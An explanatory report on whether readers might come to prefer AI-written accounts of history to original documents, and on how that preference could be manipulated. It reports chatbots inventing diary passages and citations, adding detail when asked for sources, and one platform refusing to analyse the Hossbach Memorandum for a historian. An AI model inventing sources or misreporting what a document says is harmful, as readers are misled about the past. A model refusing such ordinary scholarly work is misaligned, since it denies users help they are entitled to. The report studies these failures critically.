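# Would people come to prefer AI accounts of history to original documents, and could that preference be manipulated?

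## Original documents, accounts of them, and what it means to prefer one

Historians distinguish primary documents from secondary accounts. A primary document is a record made at the time of an event or by a participant, such as a diary, a letter, the minutes of a meeting or a photograph. A secondary account is a later writer's work based on such records, such as a textbook, a biography or an encyclopedia article. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbots have added another kind of secondary account, which anyone can get by typing a question. Here, "AI account" means an answer about the past that an AI system composes, with or without links to documents.

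Whether people would come to prefer AI accounts of history to original documents is partly a question about habits and partly about whose preference it would be. No known study has offered people a direct choice between the two, so the evidence comes from related cases, some much closer to that choice than others.

### One murder, in documents and in accounts

On 22 June 1936 a former student, Johann Nelböck, shot and killed the philosopher Moritz Schlick on a staircase of the University of Vienna. Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to meet the standards of logic and natural science. The police notes, the witness statements, the next morning's newspapers and the file of Nelböck's trial are all primary documents, but none of them is neutral. A defendant has reasons to describe his motive in a particular way, and newspapers in the authoritarian Austria of 1936 were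 censored. A historian who compares these records decades later and argues for a motive is writing a secondary account.

Whether a text is an original document or an account depends on what one wants to know. An encyclopedia article from 1950 is a secondary account of Schlick's murder, but a primary document of what educated people in 1950 believed about it. The same goes for AI accounts, and Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, collected them as primary documents. For two months in 2025 they ran a terminal in a Vienna exhibition where visitors played time travellers who had to find out why Schlick died. Five language models from OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta took turns as narrator. All received the same instructions, which contained as little history as possible, so most of what visitors read had to come from the models' training.

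Most of the games identified Nelböck as the killer. Some included people who were already dead in 1936, such as the physicist Ernst Mach, or people who never existed. The motive also varied. A game narrated by ChatGPT stressed right-wing ideology. When the researchers asked Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to check the transcript of that game for accuracy, its reply described the motives as "personal and psychological, not directly political". Output from Mistral's model also cast doubt on the direct link to ideology.

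The error rate does not carry over to a plain question to a chatbot today, because a game invites invention and the models date from early 2025. The disagreement about motive matters more. One visitor could leave believing the murder was political and another believing the killer was a deranged student, without either having seen the court file that both stories are supposed to explain. The study does not show whether they would have wanted to see it, since the game did not include the file and Jahrmann and colleagues did not study how the game changed anyone's view of the past.

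### Intermediaries before AI

Few readers have ever learned about the past without intermediaries. Offices throw away much of their paper, archivists decide which of the rest to keep and how to list it, and editors choose what to publish. Samuel Pepys, for example, wrote his diary of the 1660s in shorthand. The first published edition, in 1825, was a selection, and a complete text came out only between 1970 and 1983. For a century and a half, people who thought they were reading Pepys's diary were reading only the parts his editors had chosen. Historians choose among the records that survive, encyclopedia writers condense the historians' work, and for the last quarter of a century search engines have ranked the results.

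Chris Campbell, a doctoral candidate in modern British history at Cambridge, describes the lower end of this chain in *Back to Basics?*, a post on the North American Conference on British Studies blog. Historians' archival work turns "by degrees" into the content of popular bestsellers, whose authors repackage it, sometimes without citing it. Campbell suspects that people who know history mainly through such books will hardly notice when a chatbot omits its sources.

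An AI account of history can replace another secondary account rather than an original document. Someone who switches from Wikipedia to a chatbot may be no further from the documents than before. She may even be closer, if the chatbot links to a scanned letter she would never have found.

AI changes how other people can check the intermediary. A printed history has a named author and notes that cite particular boxes in particular archives. Its words are the same for every reader, so a rival can quote a passage and attack it. A chatbot's answer to the same question varies each time someone asks. This makes the usual methods of textual criticism hard to apply, which is partly why Jahrmann and colleagues turned to a game. Campbell asked ChatGPT what caused the British Empire's growth and got an authoritative "clear breakdown" into mercantilism, geopolitical rivalry and the civilising mission.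 The answer included sugar and cotton among the commodities but didn't mention the slave trade. That was one question on one occasion, and the next person to ask may have got a better answer. Schoolbooks have had the same omission, but critics can point to it there because it stays in print.

### How a chatbot answers a question about history

A chatbot can answer from its training alone or also use retrieval, which looks up stored texts when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The two kinds of answer can look very similar on screen.

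Training comes first in either case. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers start by running a very large body of text through the model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numerical settings, towards values that would have predicted better. The model picks up facts along with grammar, without anyone labelling them, because a model that has somehow absorbed who killed Schlick is better at continuing a sentence about his murderer. Developers then train the model further on examples of particular tasks, such as answering questions.

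Suppose someone asks a chatbot without retrieval why Schlick died. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This calculation doesn't draw on any stored documents. If the Viennese court file was in the training text, all that remains of it is a slight influence on the parameters, mixed with the influence of every article, novel and forum post that mentions the case. The reader sees only the finished prose. It may include a footnote, but the model generates that in the same way, which is how chatbots come to cite books that don't exist. Asking the chatbot where it got its information doesn't help much either. Campbell found that ChatGPT could not accurately identify its sources and that it quickly backed down when he challenged its claims.

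With retrieval, the software runs a search before the model writes. It turns the question into a query, searches the web or a fixed collection (some archives now have chatbots that search only their own holdings), ranks the passages it finds, and copies the top few into the model's input next to the question. The model then predicts its answer token by token, as before. The interface usually attaches links that the reader can open.

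This helps anyone who wants to check, but the reader still sees only part of the process. She does not see the passages that ranked too low, or the text around the ones that were selected. The link may lead to an encyclopedia article rather than an original document. A sentence with a link beside it can also go beyond what the linked page supports, because the model can still draw on its training while it writes. The reader can find this out only by reading the page, and an AI account makes that step easy to skip.

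### Displacement and steering

People often confuse two worries about this preference. The first is displacement, in which people read AI accounts instead of documents and fewer and fewer of them can tell when an account is wrong. Campbell has a similar fear, that chatbots will become a trusted source "at the expense of historians' expertise". The second is steering, in which people's liking for AI accounts comes from outside influences, such as a company's page layout, a government's rules or a training procedure that rewards pleasing answers.

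AI accounts can displace original documents without anyone steering readers, and steering can also happen without displacement. People could stop using documents because reading them is slow and they freely prefer to save the time. A company could also steer people who have never used an archive from one AI account to another, and the archives would lose no readers. Counting how many people open a document therefore helps measure displacement but gives almost no evidence of steering, which requires knowing why people opened the document or didn't.

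### What people do, what they say, and what they would endorse

"Preference" can mean three things, which may differ in the same person. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from conduct, such as which links people click. A stated preference is what people report when asked. An endorsed preference is one a person still holds after learning how it was formed and what the alternatives were. A student may say in a survey that documents are the better source and then read only the summary. Her survey answer doesn't establish which she prefers, and neither do her clicks, since the document may have been behind a paywall or in handwriting she cannot read.

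The philosopher Jon Elster explained why conduct and reports can both mislead. *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. He is criticizing the utilitarian idea that a good social choice is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, since he does not want them. But he does not want them because he believes he cannot have them, so his not wanting them cannot justify keeping them from him. The preface to the later edition adds that if preferences adapt without limit, any arrangement will end up satisfying people, and the theory no longer helps anyone choose between arrangements.

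Suppose a city closes its archive's reading room and offers a chatbot in its place. Five years later, a survey finds that residents like the chatbot and think old files are dusty and dull. The city cannot cite the survey as its reason for closing the room.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the damage comes from covert influence, where a person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation for her preference. The fox could not keep thinking the grapes were sour if he knew why he thought so. Colburn contrasts this with character planning, where a person sets out to change her own tastes. A student who makes herself read letters in an archive every Friday until she enjoys it has been shaped by a routine, but she chose that routine. It would still be her decision even if she asked someone else to change her tastes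 by covert methods.

### Three tests for a manipulated preference

In this report, a preference is manipulated if it was produced by influence that bypasses a person's judgement and that the person would reject on learning of it. Asking whether the influence was visible, whether the person would have chosen differently without it, and whether she would endorse the preference once she knew its origin can help identify such a preference.

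The question about visibility comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. "Covertly" means that she is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are both done openly, the first by offering reasons and the second by removing options. Nudges, which are small changes to the setting in which people choose, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they suspect that placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is. They also point out that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it. A daily user of a chatbot may no longer notice that her view of the past comes through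 it.

But whether an influence is hidden cannot be the only test of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among the things people ordinarily call manipulation, and nagging is hard to miss. An app that interrupts every search with an invitation to ask its assistant would be an example. Requiring intention is also a problem, because a training procedure has no intentions. The entry reports that the philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by proposing that manipulators influence people negligently, without caring whether their method shows those people any reason to do what the manipulators want. A company that tunes its answers to keep people in the app, and never asks whether it is giving them good reasons to stay, would meet that description.

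Whether the person would have chosen otherwise is an empirical question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that nobody can establish a loss of autonomy from the nature of a technology alone, without testing. The test needs a stated baseline, because every page has a layout and something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn by defenders of nudges, that arranging things on purpose is therefore harmless. In its example, passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. A fair baseline for history might be a page that gives the document and the AI account equal space.

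The question about endorsement has the longest history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) surveys an influential family of theories in which a desire is a person's own if she reflects on it and identifies with it. Harry Frankfurt's version requires that she want that desire to be the one that moves her. In other versions, whether the desire is her own depends on how she came to have it. The standard objection is that whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the reflection. Checking the reflection by further reflection raises the same problem, so defenders add conditions on how the reflection comes about, such as freedom from distorting factors.

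For a reader of history that has a practical meaning: she should know the documents at first hand before anyone asks whether she can do without them. She also needs to know more than the bare fact of influence. Susser and colleagues think a notice is not enough unless people understand who is influencing them, by what means and why. They would go further than the definition above in one respect, because they hold that hidden influence harms a person even when it serves her own ends and she is glad of the result. On the narrower definition, a preference that survives full disclosure is not a manipulated one, however bad the conduct that produced it. (Whether any taste at all would pass, given that something shapes every taste, is an objection for later.)

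### An invented reader

Marta, a retired teacher in Graz, asks the assistant on her phone why Moritz Schlick was killed. It gives her four well-written paragraphs about the politics of 1936. A small grey icon below them links to a scan of the trial file, but she doesn't open it. After a year of such answers, she tells her grandson that she would rather have the assistant than all that old paper. Her stated preference matches her revealed preference. Suppose, though, that the company tested several layouts and kept the grey icon because people who don't follow links spend longer in the app.

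Marta could see the icon but not the reason it was small. If the company has published nothing about its trials, she could not easily have found out. The influence was hidden in the sense that matters to Susser and colleagues.

An experiment could give ample evidence that the layout affects whether readers open the file, but poor evidence that it affected Marta. If the company showed the grey icon to one random group and a large, plainly worded link to another, 10 readers in 100 might open the file in the first group and 30 in 100 in the second. The layout would then have made the difference for at least 20 readers in every 100. Marta is one of the 90 who passed over the grey icon, so with nothing else to go on, the chance that she would have opened the plain link is at least 20 in 90, or about 22 per cent. Experiments on groups will nearly always leave this kind of uncertainty about an individual.

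The remaining test is whether she would endorse her preference once she understood how it came about. Suppose somebody tells her who chose the icon, how and why, and gives her an afternoon with the file and some help with the legal German. She may say that the file was slow going and that she will stay with the assistant, in which case the preference is hers, whatever one thinks of the company. Or she may be angry and want the link put where she can see it, in which case her year of contentment rested on a manipulated preference. If she gets only the explanation and doesn't mind, that is weak evidence that the preference is hers, because she still doesn't know what she has been missing.

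## A wartime diary put to three chatbots

Marta could have opened the trial file with one tap, but hardly anyone can read the diary that Setsuko S. kept as a 16-year-old in wartime Japan, because her family printed it privately in 2019 and it is not online. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, writes in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026) that he had assigned his students one paragraph of the diary, in his own translation, for several years. In spring 2026, a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether a language model had acquired that translation. He asked Google's Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan.

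### What she wrote and what the chatbots answered

Saipan is a Pacific island that Japan ruled from 1914 until American forces captured it in the summer of 1944. Setsuko never went there. She had moved to the countryside in Shizuoka, where she attended school and worked in an aeroplane factory, and she kept the diary as homework.

Her entry of 20 August, more than a month after the battle ended, begins with that day's newspaper, which had covered a *New York Times* report on the last hours of the Japanese on Saipan. The story originated with Robert Sherrod of *Time* magazine, who had written about civilians killing themselves as the battle ended. Japanese newspapers exaggerated it, and Setsuko dramatised it further. She ended by hoping to become "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice in Saipan". Sand assigns the passage because it lets students ask where she got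 her information and what shaped the way she wrote about it. Her teacher, for example, would have liked that ending. He also tells students that two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who later helped pay for her college education.

Gemini Pro's answer described a different person.

| | Setsuko's diary | Gemini Pro's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | A schoolgirl who also works in a factory | A typist for a company on Saipan |
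| Where she is | Shizuoka, on the Japanese mainland | Saipan, during the battle |
| Opening | The day's newspaper | "Now begins our cave life" |
| How she knows about the battle | From the press, weeks later | She watches American ships fill the horizon |
| Where her feelings end up | A vow to be as strong as the women who died | "Profound disillusionment" |

The line about cave life is real, but it comes from a different diary, kept by an unidentified Japanese soldier, possibly on Saipan. Sand found it with a quick Google search. Popular online accounts of the battle there often quote the diary.

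ChatGPT quoted several lines that Setsuko never wrote. When Sand asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for their sources, both added more detail to their inventions. Gemini Pro called the diary "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies" and ChatGPT called it "one of the most frequently cited", although one family had printed it for itself. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for such a diary.

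### The commonest story about Saipan

A chatbot that has not been trained on the text of the diary has little to work from except the question, which Sand reduces to a Japanese woman's name, the word "diary" and the word "Saipan". He had not mentioned the battle or suggested that she was on the island. She could have been a honeymooner long after the war, or a settler in the quiet years of Japanese rule. But most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so a model that builds its answer from probable continuations will tend to describe the battle, with caves, ships and shells.

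Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator problem". He argues that chatbots rely on the most popular sources, and so flatten the historical record and remove the voices that few people have written about. The change of mood in the invented diary is a good example, because a young woman who starts out proud and ends up disillusioned is a familiar figure in writing about war. The real Setsuko was moved by propaganda she read far from the fighting. Her entry is valuable as evidence of how that happened, and Gemini Pro's version contains none of that evidence.

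Some of Sand's other claims go further than his test supports. He now suspects that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI, but DeepSeek is also generative AI, and it didn't invent an answer. He also thinks the companies built Gemini and ChatGPT to keep users hooked, with truth as a lower priority. That may be true, and the flattery about the diary is consistent with it. But ordinary text prediction would produce the story about the battle even if the chatbots weren't designed to please users.

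Sand himself hesitates to generalise from this test, which put one question to three systems. On another attempt, DeepSeek might have made up a diary and Gemini Pro might have responded that it had no information. The question also assumed that the diary mentioned Saipan, which encourages a model to provide such material. A better test would ask ten times about each of perhaps fifty diaries, half of them online, and record whether the chatbot could search the web.

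The case bears on people's preferences in an awkward way. A stranger who asks a chatbot about Setsuko is not turning her back on the diary, because she could not have got hold of it anyway. What she gets is the impression of having learned what is in it. If somebody later offers her the original, she may reasonably reply that she already knows what it says. Her preference for the AI account would then rest on a false belief, and it is hard to see how it could survive her finding out. (A chatbot with retrieval from a collection that held the diary could do better, but somebody would have to digitise it first.)

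### A children's book and a prison register

Chatbots do better in some ways with famous documents. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, who teaches at the University of Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT exactly when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938 that she knows well, came out. It matters to historians whether the book appeared before or after events such as the November pogrom of that year. ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After she corrected this, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, and she found it there when she checked.

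In a later session, ChatGPT answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition that included a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

The Goebbels reference is evidence against the simplest fear, that AI accounts will displace original documents. An AI account led Waddington to a primary document, and she read it. She also credits AI with leading her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about. But she is a specialist who checks, and the same system later answered that the diary entry did not exist. A student who asked only in the later session would have had no reason to open Goebbels' diary.

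The historian Jesús Sanjurjo and his colleagues have found a less noticeable kind of failure while using an AI model to transcribe the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison, twelve volumes with tens of thousands of pages. The registers give each prisoner's name, age, legal condition, alleged offence, arresting authority and fate. Sanjurjo (2026) reports in *The Machine's Silences* that the model reads the old handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. When it makes a mistake, it typically leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line recording a prisoner's death.

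A transcription that omits the man's death still looks complete, and he appears to have served his sentence. The team's main defence is to have each page read twice independently and compare the readings. If only one includes the death, a person checks the photograph, but the comparison can't catch a line that both readings skip. The team also records confidence separately for each field and distinguishes what the page shows from what somebody inferred.

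This kind of loss matters especially for people who want original documents. Someone who reads the transcription believes she is reading the register itself, so she may be relying on AI output without having chosen to.

### Four kinds of loss, and who could notice them

These cases show four kinds of failure: invention, flattening, omission and inconsistency. Some are much easier for a reader to notice than others.

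An invention is something in an AI account that has no basis in the document, like the typist on Saipan. Waddington found a more extreme case when she asked Gemini to analyse a passage from *Mein Kampf*. It attributed the passage to a book by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and added a plausible context to fit the mistake. A reader can often catch inventions without special knowledge by searching for a quotation, as Sand did to trace the cave line, or by checking that a book exists. This method fails with rare documents, because a sentence that appears nowhere online could still come from a private diary.

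Flattening replaces a particular story with a typical one, and it can happen even when the records are at hand. Sanjurjo's team asked models to draft biographies of people in the prison registers, and the drafts kept becoming stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the instructions. The registers mostly show people reoffending, moving between jurisdictions, catching fever or leaving without comment. Readers are unlikely to notice flattening, since the result matches what they expected and each sentence may even be true of somebody.

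Omission is hard to see for a different reason: there is nothing on the page to doubt. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models about effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents at length, and a newer model did the same when she tested it in March 2026. Each system apologised and filled the gap when she pointed it out, but a user would already need to know about the gap to ask.

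Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, worries about a different kind of omission. He asked ChatGPT to summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. According to Scimex's *AI risks overwriting history*, he found that AI "essentially ignores" how much survivors suffered emotionally. In his article *Fragments, not prompts*, in the journal *Rethinking History*, he argues that historians are needed more than before, because somebody has to capture the emotional and moral complexity of events.

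A summary could easily go wrong in this way, because it tends to keep what survivors' stories have in common, such as deportation, camps and liberation. Something that only one person remembered, such as what her mother said at a particular moment, can look like a minor detail, even though it may be the reason to listen to her rather than read a textbook. But Burzlaff's case against replacing the testimony is stronger than his case against AI in particular, because every summary leaves things out. A tired student who had to reduce an hour of testimony to a page might drop the same moments, so showing that AI does worse would require comparing its summaries with people's.

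Waddington concludes from her sessions that only the people who least need the tool can see its failures. That seems too strong for inconsistency, where the same question gets different answers. A student who asked twice whether Goebbels mentioned the book could have got a yes and a no. She would not know which was right, but she would know she had to check. However, people rarely repeat a question after getting a fluent answer.

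Waddington also counts refusals as failures. One platform would not analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, the record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler set out his plans for war, although she had given it the link and undergraduates have read the text for decades. It replied that it was a language model and could not help. This was frustrating and probably untrue, but at least she knew she had not got an analysis. A reader who gets a refusal still wants the document, which she may not after reading a fluent invention.

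### What a count of 98,020 claims found

The historians chose subjects they knew well and wrote about the sessions that went wrong, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides a rate for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows on some search result pages, with links to the web pages they draw on.

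Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited. Then they had another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into single factual claims and compare every claim with the cited text.

The cited pages supported 89.0 per cent of the 98,020 claims. They contradicted 2.7 per cent and conflicted with each other on a further 1.4 per cent, and Xu and colleagues report these together as 4.1 per cent contradicted or conflicting. In one case an Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 7.0 per cent, the retrieved text didn't address the claim. This figure probably overestimates the share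 of unsupported claims, because the researchers skipped social media and video sites, including YouTube, the most frequently cited site, and saw only the visible part of paywalled pages.

The researchers had two people check a sample of 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each category, because using one language model to check another sounds circular. The two checkers agreed with 98 of the verdicts and found the other two too generous. Grok was less thorough when it split the Overviews into facts, missing roughly one in six.

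An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so four per cent comes to roughly one contradicted or conflicting claim for every two Overviews, although these claims may be concentrated in some Overviews. Most of what people read on these subjects did match its source pages.

"These subjects" were mainly sport, which made up half of the searches, and entertainment, which made up another 15 per cent. The study had no category for history. Trending searches are also usually about things with plenty of recent coverage, so they are very different from questions about Setsuko's diary. The 4.1 per cent therefore cannot be used as an error rate for history. It is likely to be too low for obscure documents, though nobody has measured by how much.

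The method also catches only some of the losses. Comparing claims with cited pages will expose many inventions, but it won't catch an Overview that faithfully repeats a bad web page, leaves out the most important thing on a good one, or flattens what its source says. (Xu and colleagues label a claim "omitted" when it is missing from the cited pages, whereas Sanjurjo's omissions are things in the document that are missing from the AI's version.) Measuring inconsistency would have required comparing answers to repeated searches.

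Google showed an Overview for 84.3 per cent of searches beginning with "how" and 73.4 per cent of those beginning with "why", compared with 9.5 per cent of searches that were not questions. People who search for why a historical event happened are therefore among the most likely to get an AI account, whether or not they wanted one. They can check it by opening the links, but a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that people click through to websites less often when an Overview appears.

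### Whether readers catch a wrong answer

On popular subjects, then, a reader who believes an AI account will mostly be right. For rare documents, it matters whether she becomes more careful when the answer is wrong. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2026, though neither used historical material.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the main laboratory study, a third of the 359 participants worked alone. The others had ChatGPT in the survey window and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong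 answer to others, always with a short explanation.

The participants who had ChatGPT consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. People with ChatGPT available solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles where it was right and 31.5 per cent of those where it was wrong, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. They were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

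The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates ChatGPT's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some participants counted as following ChatGPT would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the harm.

Pay and feedback together made people more likely to reject ChatGPT's wrong answers. In another of their experiments, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers ChatGPT gave them, compared with 20.0 per cent among the rest. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. People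 who ask about history out of interest usually get neither, so the stranger who asks about Setsuko will probably never learn that the typist didn't exist.

A puzzle also differs from a diary because people can solve it by thinking harder, which won't tell them what a girl in Shizuoka wrote in 1944. In the nearest parallel, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that online text hardly mentions, so that a language model would have to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six such questions and could always say they didn't know.

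In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3 per cent. Across the unpaid conditions in which the researchers counted correct answers, people were right 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly, not just to ones they would have left blank. In the experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

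Payment helped a little here too. In one version, participants were reminded before every question that they would gain ten cents for a right answer, lose ten for a wrong one and lose nothing by declining. Those with AI asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without payment, and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2. But people under the same payment rule who had no AI declined 41 per cent of the time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as an AI Overview does. Unpaid participants who saw it declined 1 per cent of the questions, while those who saw no AI answer declined 35 per cent.

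Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right has some reason to trust one built into a researcher's survey. The researchers also chose the model because it made errors. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often got the questions right, although all of them failed on the hardest. The experiments are therefore evidence of how people treat wrong answers, but they don't measure how often people will encounter them.

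They do not show a preference for AI accounts over originals either, because participants could choose an AI's answer over a blank but were not offered the film. The payment results suggest that reliance on AI depends partly on how much people care about being right, so not every accepted answer should be read as a settled preference. An experiment closer to the diary case would put a scan of the original one click away and count how many people opened it.

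It could also include a chatbot that says it has no record, as DeepSeek did. In both groups' experiments, the AI was meant to answer every time, so they didn't test whether people would accept "I don't know" from a chatbot or ask another one.

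## Archives that answer questions in their own name

Gemini and ChatGPT made up lines from Setsuko's diary, which was not online. An archive or library can partly avoid this problem by offering a chatbot that retrieves material from its own digitised holdings. The National Library of Luxembourg and the European Parliament both offer one to the public, and the US National Archives has been testing one. A visitor gets an AI account with links to original documents, so whether she opens them is close to a direct choice between the two.

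### Three tools and their users

The National Library of Luxembourg (2023) presented its chatbot to the press that October. It is free, works from about eight million newspaper articles, and requires a library card or a Google account. The *F.A.Q* on eluxemburgensia.lu, the library's portal for digitised texts, still describes the chatbot as experimental and recommends the ordinary search bar to anyone who needs more certainty.

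The European Parliament's archive chatbot, called Ask the EP Archives or Archibot, runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Euronews (2024) reported in October 2024 that the chatbot would give access to more than two million official documents going back to 1952. The European Parliament Archives still offered it in August 2026.

The American tool has made less progress. In June 2024 the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) showed its staff Google's Gemini answering questions about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. 404 Media's *'AI-Mazing Tech-Venture'* reported that employees were worried, and that the agency planned to launch a public chatbot called Archie AI that December. National Archives News' *National Archives' New Strategic Framework Emphasizes Building Capacity* (2024) announced it more modestly, as a pilot the public could test. On 9 December, Reilly's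 *Testing and Evaluation of AI-Driven Search and AI-Assisted Description* (2024) still called it a proof of concept. As of August 2026, NARA's inventory of AI projects lists "ArchiAI" as a pilot in progress and describes it as a semantic search engine, which finds records by meaning rather than by exact words. A chat interface is listed separately, as planned for a future pilot.

There is little data on how much people use Archibot. The European Parliament Archives' annual report, *2024 Jahresbericht*, gives 14,996 sessions on the public dashboard in 2024. But people also use the dashboard for ordinary searches, and Archibot was announced only in October, so most of those sessions probably didn't involve it. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* claims "hundreds of educators and students" as users and an 80 per cent cut in the time needed to search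 and analyse documents, but doesn't explain how the time saving was measured.

### A question about a bridge

*chat.eluxemburgensia.lu* (Maurer, 2023) is a set of slides by Yves Maurer, who runs the library's computing and digital innovation division. Using the question "When was the Grand Duchess Charlotte Bridge built?" as an example, the slides show how the Luxembourg tool turns a question into an answer, with some information lost at every stage.

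The first and largest loss of evidence happens before anyone asks a question, because the chatbot searches only digitised newspapers and can't use the engineers' drawings, the building contract or a worker's letters home. It doesn't have all the newspapers either. The library began digitising in 2003 and plans to finish in 2030. It tends to start with the oldest and most fragile papers, according to Journal's *A newspaper moves into the digital long-term memory*, so the chatbot is better suited to questions about the 1960s than the 1980s. The collection's run of the daily *Luxemburger Wort* stops in 1980. C2DH's *History's New Chatty Companion* (2024) describes a workshop where historians tried the chatbot and got little on the Bommeleeër affair, a series of bombings in the mid-1980s.

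Larger archives have larger gaps between what they hold and what is online. FedScoop reported that NARA had nearly 240 million digitised pages in its catalogue in October 2023. A year later, the head of the agency spoke of "literally billions of records". Even if that meant only two billion single-page records, the digitised share would be 12 per cent. The European Parliament's archives hold about five million items, which the public can consult on site in Luxembourg. Online, people can read legislative documents from 1952 to 1994 and plenary speeches up to 2004.

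Next, software turns each scanned page into text. Bad paper, poor printing and age make it misread letters, and a search engine can't find a garbled word. The chatbot no longer searches the photograph of the half-built bridge or the stories printed around the article. The library also discards articles of fewer than 100 characters, which would exclude many one-line notices.

The software then cuts long articles into sections, which gives 9.5 million passages from eight million articles, and converts each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can compare a question *q* with a passage *p* by treating their lists as arrows and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|). The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the question and passage have little in common.

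Maurer's team found that the embeddings also separated passages by language, so a German question would mostly have found German articles. They therefore translated each question into German and French and searched for articles in both. The portal also has 118,123 articles in Luxembourgish, about 1.5 per cent of the total, which are probably harder to find.

Retrieval leaves out nearly everything in the archive. The Luxembourg tool suggests about a dozen articles. Ludovic Delépine, who heads the Parliament's Archives Unit, describes Archibot's procedure in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (2025). The system cuts documents into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens. A keyword search contributes its ten best results and a search by embeddings its twenty best. Another program ranks these thirty again and keeps at most eight, dropping any that score less than 40% of the top score.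 Assuming that each of the eight is a single passage, Claude writes its answer from at most about 2,400 tokens, or roughly four printed pages.

That may be enough for the date of a bridge, but it isn't enough for a question whose evidence is scattered across fifty debates. The Luxembourg library gives the example of the Schueberfouer, an annual funfair. The chatbot cannot list the fair's opening dates unless an article already lists them.

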